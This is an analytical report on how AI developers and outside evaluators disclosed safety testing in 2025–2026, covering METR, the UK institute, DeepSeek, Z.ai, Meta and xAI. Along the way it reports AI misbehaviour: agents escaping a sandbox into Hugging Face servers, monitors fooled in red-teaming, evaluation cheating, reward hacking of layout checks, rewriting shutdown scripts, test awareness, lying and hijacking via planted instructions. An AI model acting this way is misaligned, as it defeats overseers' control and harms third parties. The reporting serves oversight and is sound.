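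Google also pays its evaluators, and both companies say that payment never depends on the findings. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but a small firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to soften its criticism. So does a non-profit that takes no money but needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

Developers' control over publication is probably the bigger problem. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-deployment results, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards. Google writes its own summaries and also has the final say. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after a review in which it may redact material. The Future of Life Institute could not determine Meta's terms.

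If five evaluators test a model and one finds something alarming, a developer that controls what is published could release the four reassuring summaries and omit the fifth. Readers might never learn that the fifth evaluator was involved. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Google has done this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. Findings can also be missing for an innocent reason, since government institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

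OpenAI's evaluators can publish without approval if they rerun their tests on the public model after release. This works for some findings, but the public model has its safeguards switched on, so evaluators may be unable to reproduce results they got from a version without them.

### What outside results add

To test OpenAI's GPT-6 models for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and deliberately planted no route into it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

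| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the test to last a lot longer. The institute also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behaviors it had not seen in its earlier simulations.

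The institute disclosed the test's limits in its blog post on the results. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. They might therefore do worse against a company whose staff were watching the network. The results still supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. This is some evidence that outside evaluators do more than reassure the public, since the institute confirmed a developer's unfavorable finding about its own product.

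The institute published these results on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched and three months after GPT-6 Astra did. Customers could not have used them to decide whether to adopt either model on release day.

A second evaluator's results on GPT-6 Astra are harder to reconcile with the Critical rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile device. But it solved none of the "Elite" challenges, and Irregular concluded that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

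OpenAI had given this same inability as its reason for rating GPT-5.5 High instead of Critical. Irregular and the UK institute may have meant different things by "hardened", since an attacker can sometimes get through a well-defended network without defeating its best-protected product. Either way, Irregular's results alone would have given a reader a more reassuring picture of the model than the UK institute's alone.

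Irregular's difficulty ratings also warrant some caution, because GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be hard but only 30% of the medium ones. In its post, Irregular praised OpenAI's commitment to testing and did not mention payment or how long it had access.

Outside evaluators can also compare developers, which is difficult to do from the companies' own cards. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of a 32-step attack on an earlier simulated network, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The same team ran the same test on both models and on several from OpenAI, so differences in method are less likely to explain the gap.

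Outside tests can go wrong in the same ways as a developer's own. In July 2026, the UK institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An independent score is more trustworthy when the evaluator has read the transcripts to see how the model achieved it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's reasoning as well as its models and found problems that a reader of the published reports would have missed. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model.

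METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The conclusion was apparently right but inadequately argued, and an outsider needed both expertise and non-public information to see this clearly.

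A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Playing the role of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that current models would find this very hard to do, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

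The terms of METR's reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's next project was much larger, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

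The main dispute was over Anthropic's statement, in its public August report, that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the report's private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

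METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was literally consistent with its central estimate, but a gap of a few hundredths is far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

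The distinction mattered because a doubling was part of Anthropic's threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

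Shortly before METR published these findings, Anthropic told investors only that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met it. The findings may have influenced that statement, but the timing alone doesn't establish that they did.

Readers cannot fully check METR's work either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but considered them acceptable in exchange for the report, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.

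That assessment seems fair. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where redactions affected them, so the public learned more than it would have from Anthropic alone. But people who doubt METR's judgment can do little to check its conclusions, because they cannot examine the evidence behind them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on a developer's employees to explain how its systems work and where to look for problems. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can do this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

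In an open letter a week later, the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The company did not give more specific reasons, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

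Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

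Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Without seeing the messages or the policy, outsiders cannot tell what happened. The researchers also warned that the communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If they are right, future evaluators at OpenAI may get the access they were promised but learn less from the people who know the models best.

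## What developers without a safety framework publish

Developers without a safety framework publish a great deal about their flagship models, but most of it covers development and performance. DeepSeek and Z.ai describe their engineering in more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic do in their system cards, but their reports contain almost nothing useful to a biosecurity official.

### What comes with a release

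DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is more than 50 pages long and mainly explains the model's architecture, training and how DeepSeek reduced the computation needed to run it on very long texts. The main results table compares the larger version, V4-Pro, with five rival models on 22 benchmarks, none of which tests hacking or knowledge relevant to weapons. The table of contents lists no section on safety. The limitations DeepSeek discusses at the end are the complexity of the architecture and gaps in its understanding of why some training techniques work.

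DeepSeek (2026) also published an eight-page model card for V4, dated 27 April. The card covers the model's size, license, intended uses and training data, but contains no test results. For people who download the weights, the entry on acceptable use refers only to the MIT License, which does not restrict what they do with the model. Judged only by documentation lag, DeepSeek's three days would be close to the adopters' record, even though the card has no information about danger.

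*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report Z.ai wrote with Tsinghua University, has a section on running the model on Chinese chips but none on safety. The three aims it describes for the general stage of reinforcement learning are correct answers, emotional intelligence and high quality on particular tasks, and they do not include refusing dangerous requests.

The report does disclose some reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. While learning to make slides, GLM-5 cut off text that was too long or manipulated the spacing to satisfy the layout checks. Z.ai closed the loopholes and treated the problem as an engineering one, whereas Anthropic looks for reward hacking as part of its risk assessment.

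In "Easter Eggs", Z.ai explains that it first released GLM-5 anonymously, as "Pony Alpha", on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' models. Z.ai wanted feedback that was not influenced by its name. A quarter of users guessed that the model was Claude Sonnet 5, and a fifth thought it came from DeepSeek. The anonymous release also meant that the public was using a frontier model without knowing which company to ask about its safety.

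There is less evidence on Alibaba and Mistral, and it is mainly blank entries in the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has no grading sheet because the institute's index of nine companies did not include it.

DeepSeek disclosed more in 2025, when it published a paper in *Nature* on its reasoning model R1. The supplement included safety tests, though these mainly covered harmful answers and jailbreaks. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the company's admission that some web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Peer review may have helped, since reviewers can ask for information that a company can leave out of a report on its own website.

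### A cyber score as an achievement

Z.ai did publish one result that bears on danger, GLM-5's score on CyberGym, the test of finding software vulnerabilities. It compared the model with its predecessor and several rivals:

| Model | CyberGym |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.6% |
| GLM-5 | 43.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.3% |

Z.ai listed its CyberGym scores under "Coding", next to software-repair tests, and called GLM-5's result a significant improvement over GLM-4.7. Anthropic also ran CyberGym's 1,507 tasks on Claude Opus 4.7, but reported the result in its assessment of cyber risk, alongside harder tests.

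Z.ai presented the score, which nearly doubled in one generation, as an achievement. A risk assessment would have covered who could now find vulnerabilities they could not find before, and whether it was still wise to let anyone download the model. Z.ai did not say what score would have worried it, and did not connect the result to its decision to release the weights.

However, Z.ai described its method fairly well. It named the software agent it used and reported that the model had no web tools, one attempt at each task and up to 250 minutes per attempt. A company trying to beat its rivals also has a strong incentive to get the best performance out of its model, which is the aim of elicitation. Its coding team may therefore measure a dangerous ability more accurately than a safety team that put little effort into the test.

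Readers can even use another company's threshold to assess a model. GLM-5 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had judged to be below its critical level for cyberattacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because similar scores on one benchmark don't establish that two models are equally dangerous. Google can also monitor its customers and block those who misuse Gemini, while Z.ai cannot do this with people who run GLM-5 on their own computers.

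DeepSeek published similar evidence about AI research without presenting it as evidence of risk. It collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30, including bug fixes and new features. V4-Pro passed 67% of them, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers about whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. Of those, 52% said yes and another 39% leaned toward yes.

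To judge whether a model could automate AI research, OpenAI uses tasks drawn from its own work, and Anthropic relies partly on the views of its staff. DeepSeek had both kinds of evidence and used them to show that V4 was a good product. A developer without a framework may therefore already have much of the data it would need for a risk assessment. It would still have to decide which results should cause concern, and it would probably need new tests for biological weapons.

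### Testing for Chinese regulators

Chinese developers may also run tests that they show only to the government. Before launching a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, a company must file it with regulators and complete a security assessment. The assessment mostly covers content, such as politically unacceptable or discriminatory answers.

The registry held 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms in April 2025, according to an article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The article describes an opaque process in which regulators periodically publish lists of approved tools and give rejected applicants little explanation. A Chinese developer could pass a demanding government assessment without publishing anything about it. But that assessment might not cover biological weapons, so a successful filing is weak evidence that the developer tested for them.

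China has so far relied mainly on guidance and draft standards to address frontier risks. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets describe a draft Shanghai standard that lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities of large models. A later article requires evaluation only for cyberattacks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document, recommends regular safety testing and warns about the spread of knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

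A binding 2022 Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications but does not specify which risks. It does not apply to Z.ai, which is in Beijing, or to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are in Zhejiang province.

Business incentives may add to the secrecy. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, told Digitimes that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising. Experts quoted in the same article thought that Chinese firms kept quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. If both claims are right, an American and a Chinese company could run the same test and only the American one might publish it.

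### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul when the Future of Life Institute released the July 2026 edition of its index. It also had not reported any of the dangerous-capability tests that the institute looked for. Chinese rules cannot explain these omissions, because Mistral is French.

Mistral is also subject to EU law, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice. Signatories commit to adopting a safety and security framework for models that pose systemic risk. They must share the framework with the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral could therefore have a framework that it has shared with regulators but not published. That might satisfy the EU, but it would not meet the Seoul commitment to publish one.

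Mistral is the only developer outside China in the index without a safety framework. Its record suggests that Chinese regulation does not fully explain the gap between adopters and non-adopters. One company is not much evidence, though, and Mistral also resembles the Chinese developers in that it releases the weights of many of its models and usually trails the American leaders. A company in that position may reason that its own model adds little danger because stronger ones are already on sale.

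### What the American government found

Outside evaluators can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot cap their queries or edit their findings. CAISI, the US government's testing center within the standards agency NIST, ran its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware. It published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) on 1 May, a week after the model came out. But outside evaluators can start only once the weights are public, and by then nobody can recall them.

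CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and chose them before it had the results. The table gives four of them.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (moving programs between languages) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
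| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% (estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 came close to the leading models on the first two benchmarks, which are public and which DeepSeek had also used. It was far behind on the other two, which CAISI developed. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks on which V4 did well, or its training may have prepared V4 better for well-known tests. A mistake in CAISI's setup is a less likely explanation, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond.

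To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. It assumed that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were more than ten times V4's.

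CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek had put the gap at three to six months. A model that trails by either margin could still add danger. OpenAI had treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology as a precaution and added safeguards to match. CAISI included some biology in its science benchmarks but did not test V4 separately for dangerous biological capabilities. If V4 matches GPT-5 in those capabilities, anyone who downloads its weights gets them without such safeguards.

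CAISI had examined three older DeepSeek models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

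These tests have an obvious political context. NIST's announcement quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates", and CAISI also scored how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The jailbreak finding still seems credible, because an evaluator hired by DeepSeek later found that DeepSeek's newer model was also vulnerable to jailbreaks.

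### DeepSeek's outside assessment

That evaluator was Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that works on AI safety and governance. DeepSeek commissioned it to test V4 Pro 0813, an update that, according to NVIDIA (2026), appeared on Hugging Face on 13 August. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, which are most of the topics that a system card from a developer with a safety framework would cover. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recorded a blank row for V4.

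Concordia's terms with DeepSeek were better than those OpenAI and Google offer their evaluators. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed on payment in advance. But Concordia published the findings in late November, 105 days after the model's release, so they could not have helped anyone decide whether to download the model in August.

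Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas. The model could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it exceeded human baselines on some benchmarks and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences.

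In behavioral tests without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to its answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The results without guardrails matter most for an open-weight model, because the download does not include the guardrails. Even these results may not be the worst case, since people with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. Concordia warned that the model often seemed to recognize the shutdown tests as tests, so the 40% figure may not predict its behavior in real use. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had described similar findings from a Chinese AI-safety group in October, including that DeepSeek's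 latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

DeepSeek published its safety framework on 3 December, a week after Concordia's assessment, so the most informative risk results for any DeepSeek model appeared before the company had adopted a framework. DeepSeek probably planned both documents together, so the framework should not be credited with prompting the assessment. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the framework refers to categories of unacceptable risk that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This makes Concordia a knowledgeable evaluator, but a slightly less detached one.

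The framework gives a new ethics committee the power to approve or block open-weight releases in the upper two of its three risk tiers. The committee must have at least seven members, according to Yicai Global. They come from DeepSeek's teams, including management, security and product, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) notes that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

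Based on Concordia's findings, V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been in the lowest tier and would not have needed the committee's approval, because its dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight models. It would still have had to pass DeepSeek's ordinary safety assessment. Its tendency to resist shutdown and its weak defenses against jailbreaks would not have raised its tier, because the tiers are based on what a model can do. Concordia emphasized that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to release.

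## Meta and xAI before and after they published frameworks

Meta and xAI both published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, so each has a record from before and after. Much else also changed at both companies over that period. Meta's reporting on dangerous capabilities became far more detailed, but only 14 months after it adopted a framework. xAI began publishing system cards and over time published them sooner, but their substance improved much less.

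In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that Meta and xAI had each failed to keep some of the promises they made in Seoul.

### Meta from Llama 3 to Llama 4

Meta reported uplift trials for Llama 3, before it had a framework, but none for Muse Spark in 2026. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a paper from July 2024, describes two trials. In the cybersecurity trial, 62 Meta volunteers attempted a hacking challenge using only the internet, then a similar one using both the internet and Llama 3. In the chemical and biological trial, pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictional attack, some with Llama 3 and some without. Meta found no significant uplift in either trial.

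Meta's first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model it rated "high" risk until it had reduced the risk to "moderate", and to stop developing any model it rated "critical".

Meta released Llama 4 two months later, on 5 April, and published its system card the same day. The card described expert-designed tests of whether the model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and challenges testing whether it could automate cyberattacks. Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but gave no scores for any of these tests. The card covered both dangers in Meta's new framework, but with less evidence than Meta had offered the year before.

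Critics were more concerned with Llama 4's ordinary benchmark scores. Fortune recalled accusations that Meta had manipulated them, and a former Meta executive's denial that the company had trained on test questions.

### Muse Spark and what else had changed

According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark was Meta's first new model in a year when it came out in April 2026. The table compares what Meta published about Muse Spark with the documents for the two Llama models.

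| | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | None | First version | Updated version |
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed |
| Chemical and biological risk | Uplift trial | Tests described, no scores | 13 scores in the summary table; "high" before safeguards |
| Cyber risk | Uplift trial and benchmarks | Tests described, no scores | Scores; "moderate or lower" |
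| Loss of control | Not covered | Not covered | Scores; "moderate or lower" |
| Documentation lag | 0 days | 0 days | 20 days |

Muse Spark has the longest documentation lag of the three, but its report is by far the most informative about danger. Meta also included unfavorable results. Muse Spark scored 47.7% on a test of agentic misalignment, which checks whether a model acts harmfully to protect itself or its goals, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta also conceded that behavioral tests could not rule out that a model was sophisticated enough to control its own results.

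Meta also assessed Muse Spark's Contemplating mode for the same three dangers, and its evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1 includes interviews with the model about its training.

Since Llama 4, Meta had set up Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. Fortune (2026) reported that the team had spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI systems from scratch, and that Meta claimed to match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the release a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception. California's SB 53 had taken effect in January.

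The switch to closed weights may be especially important. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk without safeguards and approved it only for use within Meta AI, where Meta could add refusals, misuse detection and long-term monitoring. Meta probably could not have reached the same conclusion about an open-weight release, because it could not have relied on these safeguards. Part of the report's length therefore comes from explaining safeguards that would have been much less useful on a Llama model.

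### xAI's draft framework and Grok 3

xAI (2025) released a draft framework in February 2025, as the Seoul deadline arrived. It limited the draft to future models "not currently in development", which excluded Grok 3, the model it released that month. xAI did not publish a system card for Grok 3.

xAI's draft framework was unusually concrete in naming specific public benchmarks, but its limits were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for the Virology Capabilities Test. xAI promised an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company had missed the resulting deadline of 10 May. The final version (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline.

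### Grok 4's 42-day delay

xAI launched Grok 4 on Wednesday 9 July 2025, in an hour-long demonstration that Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) covered. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the final framework, 20 August. The documentation lag was therefore 42 days, eight days longer than the public's wait for Google's dangerous-capability results on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

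TIME seems to have missed this card when it reported in late August that Grok 4 still had no safety report. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes changes xAI made to the card on 21 or 22 August, so it must have been online by then.

In July, Samuel Marks of Anthropic had called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that month that there was no information on dangerous-capability tests, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both worked for competitors, and OpenAI had itself been late to publish that year, but they were right that the public record lacked this information. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had run such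 tests. He gave no results, and xAI did not answer Nolan's questions.

xAI published the August card six weeks after the public began using Grok 4. The card supports Hendrycks in that it contains real results, some of them alarming. Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions of the virology test, where expert virologists average about 22%, and xAI called biology its area of highest concern.

The card gives little evidence of how well xAI protected the model during those weeks, because xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers", meaning in August. xAI reported that those versions answered at most 1% of harmful requests. The AI Lab Watch critique claims that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails in July, and that it still answered a direct request about making sarin, a nerve agent, after the card came out. If so, xAI was still adding basic protections during the delay.

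xAI also changed how it described outside testing. The first version of the card credited the UK AI Security Institute with testing Grok 4's hacking abilities. Within two days, according to the critique, xAI removed the institute's name without announcing the change. It kept the conclusion that "third-party testing" had found the model weaker than a human professional. There may be an innocent reason, but readers could no longer tell whose test it was.

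### What happened to xAI's thresholds

Readers can compare the draft's example limits with the scores xAI later published. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench test whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure.

| Test | Draft's example limit | Human baseline | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking |
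|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22% | 60% | 61% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 61% | 87% | 87% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38% | 47% | 37% |
| Cybench | 30% | – | 43% | 39% |
| WMDP, cyber | 50% | – | 79% | 84% |
| MASK (lying) | 50% | – | 43% | 49% |

Grok 4 exceeded all six of the draft's example limits on capabilities and stayed within only the one on lying. This was not a violation, because the limits were only examples. The draft was also unclear about whether they applied with safeguards on, and xAI measured these capabilities with safeguards off.

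In the final framework, xAI dropped the capability limits and set two limits on behavior. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK. A reasonable argument for this change is that once a company accepts that its model contains a lot of dangerous biology knowledge, a limit on knowledge has little purpose and the safeguards have to provide the protection. The company then needs good evidence that the safeguards work against determined users, but the critique faulted xAI for not reporting any red-teaming of its safeguards.

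A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied in 71.9% of cases. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework's limit on lying made no exception for either reason. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that draws on The Midas Project's tracking, Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do.

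By November, Grok 4.1 Thinking was back within the limit, at 49%. MASK has 1,000 questions, so the model passed by roughly ten.

This limit might not have improved safety much even if xAI had kept to it. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says yes has a problem with honesty, but its answer is weak evidence about whether it would resist human control. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 is better evidence about xAI's commitment to its framework than about how dangerous the model is.

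### Longer and faster cards from xAI

xAI's reporting did improve after Grok 4. In September 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) stated that the company had evaluated the model before release. The card for Grok 4.1 runs to only six pages, but in it xAI admitted a mistake in its earlier cards. It had described its refusal tests as covering several languages, including Chinese and Arabic, when it had in fact scored only the English prompts. The corrected multilingual test found that Grok 4.1 Thinking answered 7% of harmful requests, a less flattering figure than the zero reported for Grok 4.

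At the end of December, xAI (2025) rewrote its framework and declared that it complied with the new California law. It issued another version, effective 30 June 2026, shortly before its next major release.

xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. It was the company's first model since it went public and bought the coding startup Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The newsletter *Model Drop* noted that the model launched without a card, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days later. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promises detailed cards for each frontier model but sets no deadline.

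The Grok 4.5 card is much longer than its predecessors, but SpaceXAI wrote that its "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities so that customers would know where the model was most useful. The card includes a test of the model's ability to do AI research, a risk that the Grok 4 and 4.1 cards did not cover. The test consists of 29 tasks from SpaceXAI's own engineers, such as debugging training systems and checking training data. SpaceXAI presented the test as a strength, under "R&D Enablement", and did not list it among the safety areas. Z.ai, which has no framework, similarly presented its cyber score as a strength.

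SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's biology knowledge as "sub-threshold" but didn't give the threshold in that part of the card. The model scored 65.5% on the virology test, more than four times the draft's example limit.

SpaceXAI documented its next release faster. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered the launch on 12 August, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* reported that the model shipped without a card, so SpaceXAI may have posted the card somewhat later than that date. Five days after the launch, SpaceXAI corrected several results in the card, including those on hacking and lying, and listed the corrections in a change log.

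### The Future of Life Institute's rankings

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's rankings between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI also received a failing grade.

xAI's fall in rank does not necessarily mean its reporting got worse, since other companies may have overtaken it and the index covers much more than system cards. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, after Muse Spark's report but before the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6.

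The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised xAI in July 2025 to publish test results in its cards and strengthen its draft framework. xAI started publishing results the next month. A year later, the institute still found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which is consistent with what happened with Grok Code Fast 1.

### Frameworks, leadership or law

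Neither company reported better on its first major release after publishing a framework, which suggests that adopting one is not enough to improve reporting. Meta gave no scores for Llama 4, and xAI published nothing on Grok 4 for six weeks. This test may be too harsh, because Meta had probably done much of the work on Llama 4 before February 2025, and xAI's draft was not yet in force. Muse Spark and Grok Code Fast 1 might be a fairer test. Judged on those releases, Meta looks like a slow success for frameworks, but xAI released a model that broke the company's own rule within a week.

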